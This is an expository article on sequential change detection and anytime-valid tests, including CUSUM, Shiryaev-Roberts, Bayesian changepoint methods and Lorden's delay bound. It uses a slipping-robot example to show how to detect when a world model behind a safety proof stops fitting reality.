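# Detecting when a world model no longer fits the world: sequential change detection and anytime-valid tests

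## What does it mean for a world model to stop fitting the world?

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics for observations that arrive one at a time from a source whose behaviour may change at an unknown moment. It aims to detect the change soon after it happens while rarely raising a false alarm. Factories use it to catch machines that have gone out of adjustment, and network operators use it to spot intrusions. A more recent use is in autonomous systems such as robots and software agents. To prove that such a system is safe, engineers need a mathematical description of its surroundings, and the proof applies only while the surroundings match that description. A statistical test running alongside the system can check for a mismatch.

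A world model is a description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, in which the world model should predict what each possible output of the AI would lead to. For testing, this means that the model gives a probability distribution over the next observation, given everything observed so far and the next action.

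*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy example in which a robot moves along a line of cells. According to the robot's model, each move succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise the robot slips into the neighbouring cell on the wrong side. The model omits a wind that shifts 0.2 of probability towards the right, so a robot heading left actually slips on 45% of its moves. If the robot keeps heading left and the wind starts at some unknown moment, the slip rate rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and the only evidence of the change is the sequence of slips and successful moves.

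### What the proof covers

In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier checks the system against a safety specification and produces a statement of the form "under this model, harm has probability at most ε". Suppose the robot falls off a ledge if it slips three times in a row at a certain spot. The slip rate in the model is 0.25, so a verifier can certify that the probability of a fall under the model is 0.25³, or 1.6%. Once the wind blows, the real slip rate is 0.45 and the probability of a fall is 0.45³, or 9.1%. The proof is still correct, but the model it relies on no longer describes the robot. The proof also puts no limit on the real risk, since it would still be correct if the real slip rate were 0.9 and the robot fell 73% of the time.

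One can try to put a number on the model's own reliability. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most r at each step, a policy that a verifier has proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − r)ⁿ. This bound decays fast. With r at one in a thousand and a thousand steps it is only 37%, and r has to fall to one in ten thousand before it recovers to 90%. They also warn that a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and they want the model, or the relevant parts of it, to be open to monitoring while the system runs. The stakes grow when several systems share a model: Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* points out that an error in it can spread to every certification that relies on it. (There is another option, which is to monitor the proof's certificate itself, as Giacobbe,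 Henzinger and colleagues (2026) do in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*.)

### Validity as a null hypothesis

The null hypothesis, which is the claim a test tries to refute, is here that the model is valid. Kurečka and colleagues define a model as valid if, after every history that can occur, it admits the true distribution of the next observation. A simple model admits only one distribution per history, which must equal the true one. A robust model admits a set of distributions, called its uncertainty set, which must contain the true one.

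The larger set matters because an estimated slip rate is almost certainly not exact. If engineers estimated a rate of 0.25 from 400 trial moves, the standard error would be about 0.02, so the null hypothesis that the rate is exactly 0.25 would almost certainly be false before the robot set off. Kurečka and colleagues call monitoring a single learned model uninformative for this reason. Their robust version of the robot's model includes any slip rate between 0.15 and 0.35, which excludes the windy rate of 0.45. A rate that varies between 0.20 and 0.30 from one move to the next does not violate the model, because the true process may use a different admissible distribution at every step.

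A monitor is a procedure that checks observations as they arrive and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. An alarm while the model is still valid is a false alarm. The strictest common requirement limits the lifetime false-alarm probability, which is the chance that the monitor *ever* raises a false alarm, however long it runs. This probability must stay below a chosen level α, often 5%, under every process that the model admits. Within that limit, the goal is a short detection delay, meaning few observations between the change and the alarm.

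*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no hypothesis with a measure of how well the model predicts, on the grounds that all models are wrong but some predict usefully. Its monitor outputs an interval for the model's average prediction score, which with high probability contains the true average at every moment. This gives more information about the size of an error than a yes-or-no test does. But a safety proof needs its assumptions to hold at every step, and a good average score does not guarantee that, so the null hypothesis above seems better suited to backing a proof.

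### How a model can be wrong

A model may be wrong from the start, because an expert overlooked something or the training data were noisy, so evidence against it can accumulate from the first observation. An abrupt change is harder to detect, because the earlier observations came from a world in which the model was right, and a test that weighs all observations equally will still count them in the model's favour long after the change. Slow drift has no single moment of change. Dalrymple and colleagues mention human drivers who might become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. Each week would look much like the last, yet a safety figure measured in the first year could be badly off by the third.

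Unlike all of these, an event to which the model gives probability zero refutes the model without any statistics, provided the sensors work. An example is the robot turning up two cells away after one move. The monitor of Kurečka and colleagues raises an alarm at once when such an event occurs. Henzinger and colleagues describe a more worrying example. Some safety arguments depend on the system entering a region of states that, under the model, it can never leave. A single observed exit puts the guarantee in doubt.

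A single observation can refute a model outright only if the model gave it zero probability. Many learned models give every outcome a nonzero probability, but one surprising observation can still be nearly decisive. If the model gives an outcome one chance in a million and a rival description gives it one in a hundred, a single occurrence favours the rival by a factor of 10,000.

### Weighing slips and clean moves

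That factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under the changed world divided by its probability under the model. Ratios from successive observations multiply, so it is convenient to take natural logarithms and add. For the robot:

| | Slip | Clean move |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the model | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability in the changed world | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.80 | 0.733 |
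| Log likelihood ratio | +0.588 | −0.310 |

Nine slips in twenty moves give a total of 9 × 0.588 − 11 × 0.310, or about 1.88, which means the record is about 6.5 times more probable under the changed world than under the model. With five slips in twenty, the total is −1.71, and the record is about 5.5 times more probable under the model.

While the wind blows, the average contribution of a move is 0.45 × 0.588 − 0.55 × 0.310 = +0.094, which is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the changed world from the model. Before the change, the average is 0.25 × 0.588 − 0.75 × 0.310 = −0.086. So the running total tends to fall while the model is right and rise once it is wrong, and the KL divergence is the average rate of that rise. Ramdas and Wang (2024) use the law of large numbers in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* to show that, with independent observations, the total divided by the number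 of observations converges to the KL divergence.

A few moves can't settle the question, though, because a single move's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.45, nearly five times the average gain of 0.094. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 20, a log total of 3.0. If the model is right, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the wind has blown from the first move, the alarm should come after roughly 3.0 / 0.094, or 32 moves. Raising the threshold to 1,000 lowers the bound on false alarms to 1 in 1,000 and lengthens the wait to about 74 moves.

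The timing of the change also matters. If the wind starts only after 1,000 calm moves, the total has by then fallen to around −86 and needs more than 900 windy moves to reach the threshold. A plain running total is therefore a poor test for a model that went wrong later, though it is reasonable for one that was wrong from the start.

### Why a daily 5% test fails

A simpler plan would be to run an ordinary significance test every evening. Suppose the robot makes 100 moves a day and its operators raise an alarm if it slips 33 or more times. If the model is right, they raise an alarm on just under 5% of days. When the wind is blowing, they raise one on about 99% of days, so the test works very well for a single day.

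Repeating a test with a 5% false alarm rate every day raises the chance of at least one false alarm above one half within two weeks and to 99% after 90 days. A monitor like this is certain to flag a correct model eventually, and operators who have seen several false alarms will probably stop paying attention.

Testing all the data so far each evening only slows the growth of the false-alarm rate, because successive tests share most of their data. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson showed doctors that ten unadjusted looks at a clinical trial's accumulating data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. Ten independent tests would have raised it to 40%. The rate keeps growing with further looks because the standardised excess of slips keeps fluctuating, and over a long enough run its peaks exceed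 any fixed cut-off. Ramdas and Wang state that, for typical tests, someone who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below 5% will reject a true hypothesis with probability 1. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

Simulations show that repeated testing inflates false positives in finite runs too. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari and colleagues (2015) simulated normal data with no effect and applied a standard test after each observation. By 10,000 observations, the false-positive rate was more than twice the nominal rate, even under a stopping policy that also took the test's power into account. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated runs of survey experiments with no true effect. Continuous checking with ordinary p-values severely inflated the false-positive rate, while a test built for continuous checking kept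 it below 5%.

McPherson's remedy for his doctors was to plan ten looks in advance and use a threshold of 1.07% at each. That works for a trial because it ends, but a robot in service has no planned last look, so its monitor needs a test that can run indefinitely.

### A test without an end, and what its silence means

The best-known early sequential test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, does end. It tracks the likelihood ratio and stops at an upper threshold, where one rejects the null hypothesis, or at a lower one, where one accepts it. Checking after every observation doesn't in itself make a test need more data. Ramdas and Wang report that telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with 5% error either way, takes 280 tosses with a fixed-sample test and about 140 on average with Wald's.

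The lower threshold makes no sense for a monitor, because a model that passes today's test may fail tomorrow's. That leaves a one-sided test, a kind that Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins proposed in 1967, as *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls* (2025) recounts. If the null hypothesis is true, such a test runs forever with probability at least 1 − α, and if the alternative is true, it eventually stops with probability 1. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains that, unlike in Wald's tests, the user can reject the null hypothesis or keep testing but can never accept it.

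A model can be wrong even if its monitor has raised no alarm. The change may be too recent for enough evidence to have built up, or the monitor may not test for that kind of error. The robot's log total, tuned to a slip rate of 0.45, rises on average only when the true rate exceeds about 0.345. If the rate has risen from 0.25 to 0.30, the simple model is wrong, but the total still falls by 0.041 per move on average, as it would if the model were right. In the coin example, Wald's test rejected fairness in only about half of the runs when the true chance of heads was 55%. Even a monitor that never raises an alarm meets every validity requirement, because its false-alarm probability is zero.

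Henzinger and colleagues concede that without assumptions about the environment, the observed history supports conclusions about how well the model has done so far but very little about the model as a whole. For example, a robot that has never visited the far end of the line has no data on the wind there. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in planning, execution or later updates can still lead to unsafe decisions.

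## How do CUSUM and Bayesian change-point tests work?

Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides between two fixed hypotheses. For the robot, these would be "the slip rate is 0.25 throughout" and "the slip rate is 0.45 throughout". For a 5% chance of error either way, the thresholds for the running log total are about ±2.94, the logarithms of 19 and 1/19.

In calm air the total falls by 0.086 per move, so the test accepts the model after about 30 moves and ends. If the wind starts on move 1,000, the test is no longer running. Operators could begin a new test whenever the old one accepts, which helps a good deal. But if the wind rises in the middle of a test, the total may already be close to −2.94, and at 0.094 per move it takes about 31 extra moves to climb back to zero. These problems arise because both of Wald's hypotheses describe the whole sequence, whereas the real sequence is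 calm at first and windy later, and nobody knows when the change happens.

### Judging each observation alone

The oldest method is a chart that Walter Shewhart proposed while working on industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. It keeps no running total and raises an alarm the first time a single observation falls outside fixed limits. This doesn't work for the robot's individual moves, because each move is either a slip or not, and an alarm at every slip would mean a false alarm every four moves on average. But one can chart batches of moves instead. The evening test from the previous section, which raises an alarm at 33 slips in 100 moves, is in effect a Shewhart chart, and it raises a false alarm about once every three weeks.

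The chart discards any count below the limit. Suppose a light wind raises the slip rate only to 0.30. The chance of an alarm is then about 29% each evening, and a day with 31 slips has no effect on the next day's test, even if the three days before it looked the same. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this "information loss". They also report that, for a given false-alarm rate, the chart has the best chance of catching a change on the observation where it occurs. It therefore suits large, sudden changes but is slow to detect small ones.

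### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page found a middle way between keeping everything and keeping nothing. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up log likelihood ratios as Wald's test does, but returns to zero whenever the sum would fall below it:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log Λ_t), with W_0 = 0,

where Λ_t is the likelihood ratio of observation t. The monitor raises an alarm when W_t exceeds a threshold b. This amounts to running Wald's test with its lower threshold at zero and starting afresh each time the total gets there.

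In this hand-worked example, the robot makes four calm moves and the wind starts at move 5. A slip adds 0.588 and a clean move subtracts 0.310. The threshold is 2, which is far too low for real use but keeps the example short.

| Move | Outcome | Plain running total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | −0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | slip | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 3 | clean | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| 4 | clean | −0.34 | 0 |
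| 5 (wind starts) | slip | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 6 | clean | −0.07 | 0.28 |
| 7 | slip | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 8 | slip | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| 9 | clean | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 10 | slip | 1.39 | 1.73 |
| 11 | slip | 1.98 | 2.32 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the seventh windy move, which is quick because five of those seven moves were slips, more than the wind usually causes. From move 4 onwards the CUSUM is 0.34 higher than the plain total, because the plain total's lowest point is 0.34 below zero. After 1,000 calm moves the gap would be about 86. The CUSUM avoids this deficit, which made the plain total useless for detecting late changes.

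The evidence that the wind began at move k is the sum of the log ratios from move k up to now. At move 11, that sum is 2.32 for a start at move 5, 2.29 for move 2, 1.98 for move 1 and 0.59 for move 11. Because of the floor at zero, the CUSUM equals the largest of these sums over all possible starts, so it measures the evidence for the start that fits the data best.

CUSUM needs to store only one number, W, to find the stretch of moves ending at the present one that has the highest sum. That stretch either extends the best stretch that ended one move earlier or begins now, and extending is better exactly when the earlier sum was above zero. If no start gives a positive sum, W is zero and the best explanation of the data is that nothing has changed yet. The estimated start can be very uncertain. In the trace, the correct start is move 5, but its sum is only 0.03 higher than that of move 2,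 a likelihood ratio of about 1.03.

The threshold sets the trade between false alarms and delay. Xie and colleagues illustrate it with a normal variable whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations, a shift that no one could see in a plot. On one simulated run, a threshold of 2 caught the change after 60 observations, while a threshold of 1 gave a false alarm at observation 112. (The run was a lucky one, since the sum gains only 0.005 per observation on average after such a small change.)

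The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. A CUSUM with threshold b has an ARL of at least e^b, as Halme and Koivunen (2026) note in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, so b = 6.9 guarantees an ARL of at least about 1,000 observations. The bound is loose, so engineers usually find a lower threshold by simulation. A guaranteed ARL is weaker than a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With a threshold of 3.0, the plain log-likelihood ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever raising one. The CUSUM starts over each time it returns to zero, so it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually if the sequence continues forever without a change. At the same threshold, the bound guarantees only that the average wait is at least 20 observations.

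The procedure does not require the observations to be independent. Xie and colleagues describe a generalised CUSUM in which each ratio compares the probabilities of the new observation under the changed and unchanged worlds, given all earlier observations. A world model already supplies these conditional probabilities for the unchanged world. If the robot's model gave different slip rates for different cells, the operator would use the current cell's rate to form the ratio.

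### Summing over start times instead

Keeping the best start discards the evidence for all the others. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which Albert Shiryaev proposed in the early 1960s and S. W. Roberts proposed independently in 1966, adds them up. Its statistic is the sum, over every possible start, of the likelihood ratio for that start, and it too has a one-line recursion:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × Λ_t, with R_0 = 0.

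The 1 accounts for the possibility that the change begins at the current move. Over the robot's eleven moves, R takes the values 0.73, 3.12, 3.02, 2.95, 7.11, 5.95, 12.5, 24.3, 18.6, 35.2 and 65.2. A start at move 5, which CUSUM picks, contributes 10.2 to the final sum, or 16%, and a start at move 2 contributes 9.8. Most of the evidence for a change therefore comes from starts other than move 5.

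While the slip rate is 0.25, the likelihood ratio averages 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 0.733 = 1, so R rises by an average of exactly 1 per move. If the slip rate had stayed at 0.25, the expected R after 11 moves would be about 11, but here it is 65. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev–Roberts Change-Point Detection Procedure under Parameter Misspecification* (Du, Polunchenko and Sokolov, 2015) shows how this property gives a false-alarm guarantee. At the moment of a false alarm, the average value of R equals the average number of moves elapsed. R must be at least the threshold A at that moment, so the ARL is at least A. The argument works for any pair of distributions.

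The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic is a sum of positive terms and the CUSUM statistic is the largest of those terms, so with equal thresholds Shiryaev-Roberts raises its alarm no later than CUSUM does, whether the alarm is true or false. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, stress that a fair comparison therefore needs quite different thresholds. With thresholds matched for normal data, they found a significant difference between the two only for small changes. CUSUM is optimal for the worst possible moment of change, and Shiryaev-Roberts is optimal for a change in the distant future after many false alarms and restarts.

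### A probability that the change has happened

Unlike the two statistics above, Shiryaev's statistic p is a probability, namely the probability that the change has happened given the data so far. The monitor raises an alarm when p crosses a threshold. To compute p, Shiryaev treated the time of the change as random and gave it a geometric prior, meaning that a change that has not yet started has the same chance ρ of starting at each step.

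Each update has two steps. The first raises p to q = p + (1 − p)ρ to allow for the change starting now. The second applies Bayes' rule to the new observation, which gives a new p of qΛ / (qΛ + 1 − q). If ρ = 0.01, meaning the operators expect wind about once in 100 moves, and p is currently 0.10, then q = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109. If the robot slips, p rises to (0.109 × 1.8) / (0.109 × 1.8 + 0.891) ≈ 0.18. If the move is clean, p falls to 0.082.

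Starting from p = 0, the eleven moves in the table bring p to 41%. With ρ = 0.001, the same moves bring it to only 6%, and the difference is due entirely to the prior. As ρ shrinks towards zero, the odds of a change divided by ρ converge to the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, so one can read that statistic as the Bayesian answer for someone who thinks all change times are equally likely.

If the monitor raises an alarm when p, the probability that the change has already happened, reaches 95%, there is at most a 5% chance that the alarm is false. This is true whenever the alarm is raised, so the overall probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. Shiryaev proved that, when the prior is right, no rule with the same false-alarm probability has a shorter average delay.

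The 5% depends on the prior being right, because it is an average over change times drawn from that prior. Suppose the operators set ρ = 0.01 but the wind really arrives about once in 10,000 moves. In calm air, a 95% threshold with ρ = 0.01 produces a false alarm about every 1,500 moves, so in nearly nine runs out of ten the robot has a false alarm before it meets the wind. Setting ρ too low delays detection. If wind is frequent and ρ = 0.001, the monitor needs a likelihood ratio ten times as large as with ρ = 0.01 to reach 95%, which takes roughly 25 more windy moves.

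An ARL guarantee avoids this, and a Bayesian test can have one too. Halme and Koivunen simulated normal data whose mean rises from 0 to 0.5, with CUSUM, Shiryaev-Roberts and two versions of Shiryaev's test (ρ = 1/1000 and ρ = 1/50), all set to an ARL of 1,000. Every test was slowest when the change came at the first observation. CUSUM had the shortest delay in that case, and the other three were faster when the change came later. The robot's wind is about as hard to detect as a shift of 0.43 standard deviations, so the same pattern probably holds for it.

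Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026) point out in *Bagel* that a fixed prior gives too much weight to early change times when operators stop and intervene at an alarm. If they are still monitoring, an early change is less likely, because it would probably have set off the alarm by now. They suggest holding the total prior probability of a past change constant and spreading it over the recent past, either equally or with less weight on more distant times. They then set the threshold using data without any change, so the assumed probability of a change doesn't affect the test, since a different value would only lead to a different threshold. The equal-weight version is close to Shiryaev-Roberts.

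### Tracking the length of the current run

Shiryaev's rule needs a single post-change slip rate and allows only one change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) removed both restrictions. Its method keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the most recent change. One motivating example was a robot that navigates by past sensor data in a building where someone may since have closed a door. Fearnhead and Liu independently removed the same restrictions that year.

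At each step the current run either grows by one or ends. The probability that it ends is the hazard rate H. If the gaps between changes have a geometric distribution with mean λ, the hazard is constant at 1/λ. Each candidate run length also comes with its own forecast, which the algorithm learns only from the observations in that run. One update goes as follows:

1. Multiply the weight of each run length by the probability that its forecast gave to the new observation.
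2. Pass a share 1 − H of each product on to a run one step longer.
3. Collect the remaining shares into a new run of length zero.
4. Divide everything by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

In the robot example, H = 0.01 and every slip rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any data from a run. After s slips in n moves of a run, the predicted probability of a slip on the next move is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose only two run lengths have non-negligible probability, and the robot slips.

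| Hypothesis | Weight before | Forecast of a slip | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 100 moves with 25 slips | 0.90 | 26/102 = 0.255 | 0.755 |
| Run of 5 moves with 4 slips | 0.10 | 5/7 = 0.714 | 0.235 |
| New run starting now | – | – | 0.010 |

One slip has more than doubled the weight of the recent change. With a constant hazard rate, the weight of the new run equals that rate at every update, whatever the data, because the same fraction of each product goes to the new run. An operator who watched only the probability of "a change right now" would therefore see a constant value. The evidence appears a few moves later, as weight builds up on short runs, so a sensible alarm rule would use the total weight on runs shorter than, say, 20 moves.

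Adams and MacKay wanted good forecasts of the next observation and did not propose an alarm rule. They demonstrated the method on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, daily returns of the Dow Jones index in 1972–75, and a century of coal-mining disasters. In the well data the run length drops to zero where the signal visibly jumps, but they report no error rates. Later papers rarely supplied them, according to *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023), which uses a restarted version of the detector. That version has proven bounds on false alarms and detection delay for yes-or-no data, such as the robot's slips.

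A second gap matters more for checking a world model. The method compares the present run with the one before it and never uses the model's own slip rate of 0.25. If the wind has blown since the robot's first move, the algorithm learns a slip rate of 0.45 from the start, and there is no change for it to detect. To test the model itself, one would have to fix the first run's forecast at 0.25 and learn a rate only for the runs after it.

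The number of possible run lengths grows by one with every observation, so an exact version slows down as it runs. Adams and MacKay discard run lengths in the tail once their combined probability drops below a small limit, such as one in ten thousand. Yang and colleagues merge neighbouring change times whose estimates of the new behaviour are similar. This keeps some probability on every past moment, and in their tests it gave a more accurate picture of when the change occurred than discarding did.

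### What each test must know beforehand

| Test | Law before the change | Law after the change | Time of the change | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | exact | one specified law | no assumption | ARL of at least e^b |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | exact | one specified law | no assumption | ARL of at least A |
| Shiryaev | exact | one specified law | geometric prior with rate ρ | probability of at most α, averaged over the prior |
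| Adams and MacKay | prior over possible laws | same prior | hazard rate | none built in |

For the first three tests, errors in the table's entries have different effects. If the assumed law after the change is wrong, CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts keep their false-alarm guarantee, since the ratio still averages 1 under the model, but they take longer to detect the change. The delay depends on the size of the change. A CUSUM designed for a slip rate of 0.45 gains 0.049 per move if the true rate is 0.40, against 0.054 for one designed for the true rate, so it is about a tenth slower. At a true rate of 0.35 it gains 0.004 instead of 0.025, and is about six times slower. Du and colleagues found the same tendency when they computed the effect of assuming the wrong change in Shiryaev-Roberts on normal data. The effect was worst for faint changes and strict false-alarm limits. Some versions of these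 tests allow for an unknown post-change law, but they are somewhat slower.

An error in the law before the change is more serious because it breaks the false-alarm guarantee. If the robot's true calm rate is 0.35, which the robust version of its model allows, the CUSUM for 0.25 against 0.45 drifts slowly upwards and keeps raising alarms about a valid model. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) designs the test around the hardest pair, the two admissible laws that are most difficult to tell apart. For calm rates up to 0.35 and windy rates from 0.45, this means a CUSUM for 0.35 against 0.45. It gains an average of only 0.021 per move in a 45% wind, so it needs more than four times as many moves as the original to reach the same threshold. The longer delay seems acceptable because false alarms stay within their limit for every calm rate the model allows. The paper proves that under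 suitable conditions such designs are optimal for the worst case. The result is weaker for Shiryaev's test, whose average delay can exceed the design's bound if the true calm law differs from the one in the hardest pair. The CUSUM's worst-case delay does not have this problem.

### Outliers

So far every observation has been a slip or a clean move, and no single one can change the total by more than 0.588. Sensor readings have no such limit. If a CUSUM tests for a rise in a normal mean from 0 to 0.5 with a threshold of 6.9, a single faulty reading 20 standard deviations above 0 adds 9.9 to the sum and triggers the alarm. Bayesian run-length detection has the same weakness, because a new run with a wide forecast gives an extreme reading a higher probability than a long run with a narrow forecast does.

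Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) demonstrate this in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* with Dow Jones data from the day in April 2013 when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The index fell by 150 points in seconds and then recovered. The standard method marked three changes, and their robust version marked none. The robust version replaces the usual Bayesian update for each run with one that limits how far any single observation, however extreme, can shift the estimates. It runs about as fast as the standard method.

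In ten simulated series of 600 observations, each with six true changes and 2% outliers, 91% of the changes that the robust method reported were real, against 60% for the standard method. The robust and standard methods found similar shares of the true changes (88% and 83% respectively). The average delay was 1.64 observations for the robust method and 1.05 for the standard one. The paper concludes that robustness causes no delay, but with only ten series and a spread of 1.5 in the standard method's delays, the experiment can hardly show whether that is true.

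Later work by Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, does find a drawback. They study a relative of run-length detection that keeps a library of past regimes so that it can recognise one when it returns. The robot could then recognise last week's wind instead of learning it again. They prove that protecting the estimates within each regime from outliers is not enough. As an outlier grows more extreme, the algorithm assigns an ever higher probability to a new regime, because a new regime starts with wide uncertainty and so penalises the outlier least.

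The method combines the protected estimates with decisions about regimes over short batches of observations, so that one bad reading cannot trigger a switch. On financial order-book data, hourly electricity demand and a synthetic system, it cut one-step forecasting error by up to 67% compared with other online Bayesian methods. Lower forecasting error does not translate directly into a false-alarm rate. Larger batches slow the detection of real changes, and the paper calls some lag inevitable.

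This lag matters especially for a safety monitor, because one extreme reading may be a faulty sensor or the first sign that the model is wrong. A method that discounts the reading treats both cases alike until more data arrive. An operator using such a method would be wise to also keep the immediate alarm for zero-probability events.

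## How quickly can a change be detected without too many false alarms?

Statisticians have worked out how quickly a monitor can detect a change for a given limit on false alarms. The answer depends on how they count false alarms and measure delay.

### Two limits on false alarms

If the robot's operators restart their monitor after each alarm, an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 means one false alarm, on average, per 10,000 moves when nothing has changed. A limit on the lifetime false-alarm probability instead caps the chance of ever having a false alarm. Statisticians mostly use the ARL because, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, the probability of a false alarm before the change is not well defined when the time of the change is unknown and has no prior distribution.

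A monitor cannot have both a finite ARL and a lifetime guarantee, as Tartakovsky points out in *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems*. A finite ARL means that a false alarm is certain to happen eventually, so a monitor with a 95% chance of never raising one has an infinite ARL. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) recommends the lifetime limit where a false alarm is unacceptable and the ARL where an occasional one is tolerable. One false alarm a month could be tolerable for a robot that pauses for ten minutes after each alarm, but the lifetime limit is better suited to an alarm that permanently retires a satellite.

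### Two measures of delay

The delay depends on when the change comes and on what the monitor saw before it. A CUSUM that is at 5 when the wind starts needs much less further evidence than one that is at 0. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) notes that, for a given ARL, no procedure has the shortest expected delay for every possible change time. Theorists therefore compare procedures by their worst case.

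In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed measuring detection delay as the expected number of observations from the change to the alarm, for the worst change time and the worst possible history before it. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic measure, which still takes the worst change time but averages over the histories in which the monitor had not yet raised an alarm. The two measures agree for CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts. Both test statistics start at their lowest value, so their worst case is a change before the first observation, as Moustakides and colleagues observe.

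### Lorden's bound

Lorden proved that for a large average run length γ, the worst-case delay of any monitor is at least about

log γ / KL,

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the changed world from the model. He also proved that a CUSUM with threshold log γ achieves this.

A CUSUM does so well because it is equivalent to starting a new one-sided test at every move and raising an alarm as soon as any of these tests does. Each test adds up log likelihood ratios from its starting move and raises an alarm when the sum reaches log γ. If nothing changes, the chance that a given test ever raises an alarm is at most 1/γ, and Lorden showed that the ARL of the whole collection is then at least γ. After a change, the test that started at that moment gains KL per move on average, so it needs about log γ / KL moves, and the other tests can only bring the alarm forward. The value of the CUSUM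 is the largest of the tests' sums.

A counting argument suggests why no monitor can be much faster. Suppose a monitor usually detects the wind within 50 moves. Over 50 windy moves the log likelihood ratio averages 50 × 0.094 = 4.7, so a typical record that sets off the alarm is about e^4.7, or 110, times more probable in wind than in calm. Calm air must then produce such records about once in 110 stretches of 50 moves, or a false alarm roughly every 5,500 moves. Each extra move of permitted delay raises the achievable run length between false alarms by about 10%, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length.

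For the robot, whose slip rate rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the numbers are:

| Average run length | Delay from Lorden's formula | Approximate delay of a CUSUM tuned to exactly this run length |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74 moves | 38 moves |
| 10,000 | 98 moves | 62 moves |
| 1,000,000 | 147 moves | 111 moves |

The two columns differ because Lorden's result describes the limit of very large γ. A CUSUM threshold of log γ is higher than necessary (for the robot, it gives a true ARL of roughly 17 times γ), so operators who tune the threshold by simulation can lower it and detect the change about 36 moves sooner. This saving stays about the same as γ grows, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the delay. Operators who set the threshold to log γ and rely on the guarantee alone will see delays close to those in the middle column.

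Raising the run length a thousandfold, from 1,000 to 1,000,000, adds only 73 moves to the delay. Faint changes take much longer to detect. If the slip rate rises only from 0.25 to 0.30, the KL divergence falls from 0.094 to 0.0064, and the formula gives a delay of about 1,440 moves at a run length of 10,000. A CUSUM designed for 0.30 and tuned to that run length needs about 500, so the formula overestimates the delay especially badly here. The divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change, so by this formula a shift a quarter as large takes about fifteen times as long to detect.

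### Which tests are exactly optimal

In 1986, George Moustakides extended Lorden's result from large γ to every γ. He proved that if the observations are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known, no procedure with the same ARL beats CUSUM on Lorden's measure, provided that CUSUM's threshold gives an ARL of exactly γ.

*On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Pollak and Tartakovsky, 2007) proves that Shiryaev-Roberts has the shortest average delay of any procedure with the same ARL when operators restart the monitor after each false alarm and the real change comes only after many restarts. Because such a change arrives at an unpredictable point between two restarts, the average weights the delay at each point by the chance that the monitor gets that far without a false alarm. This criterion seems better suited to a robot that spends years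 in service, whereas Lorden's suits an operator who fears that the model was wrong on the first day.

Pollak's measure took much longer to solve exactly. Pollak showed that the gap between Shiryaev-Roberts with a randomised starting value and the optimum shrinks to zero as γ grows. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) solved the problem for every finite γ. The method describes a monitor by the probability that it is still running after each possible record of observations. For a given delay r, it finds the monitor with the longest run length among those whose conditional delay never exceeds r. The optimal delay is the smallest r at which that run length reaches γ.

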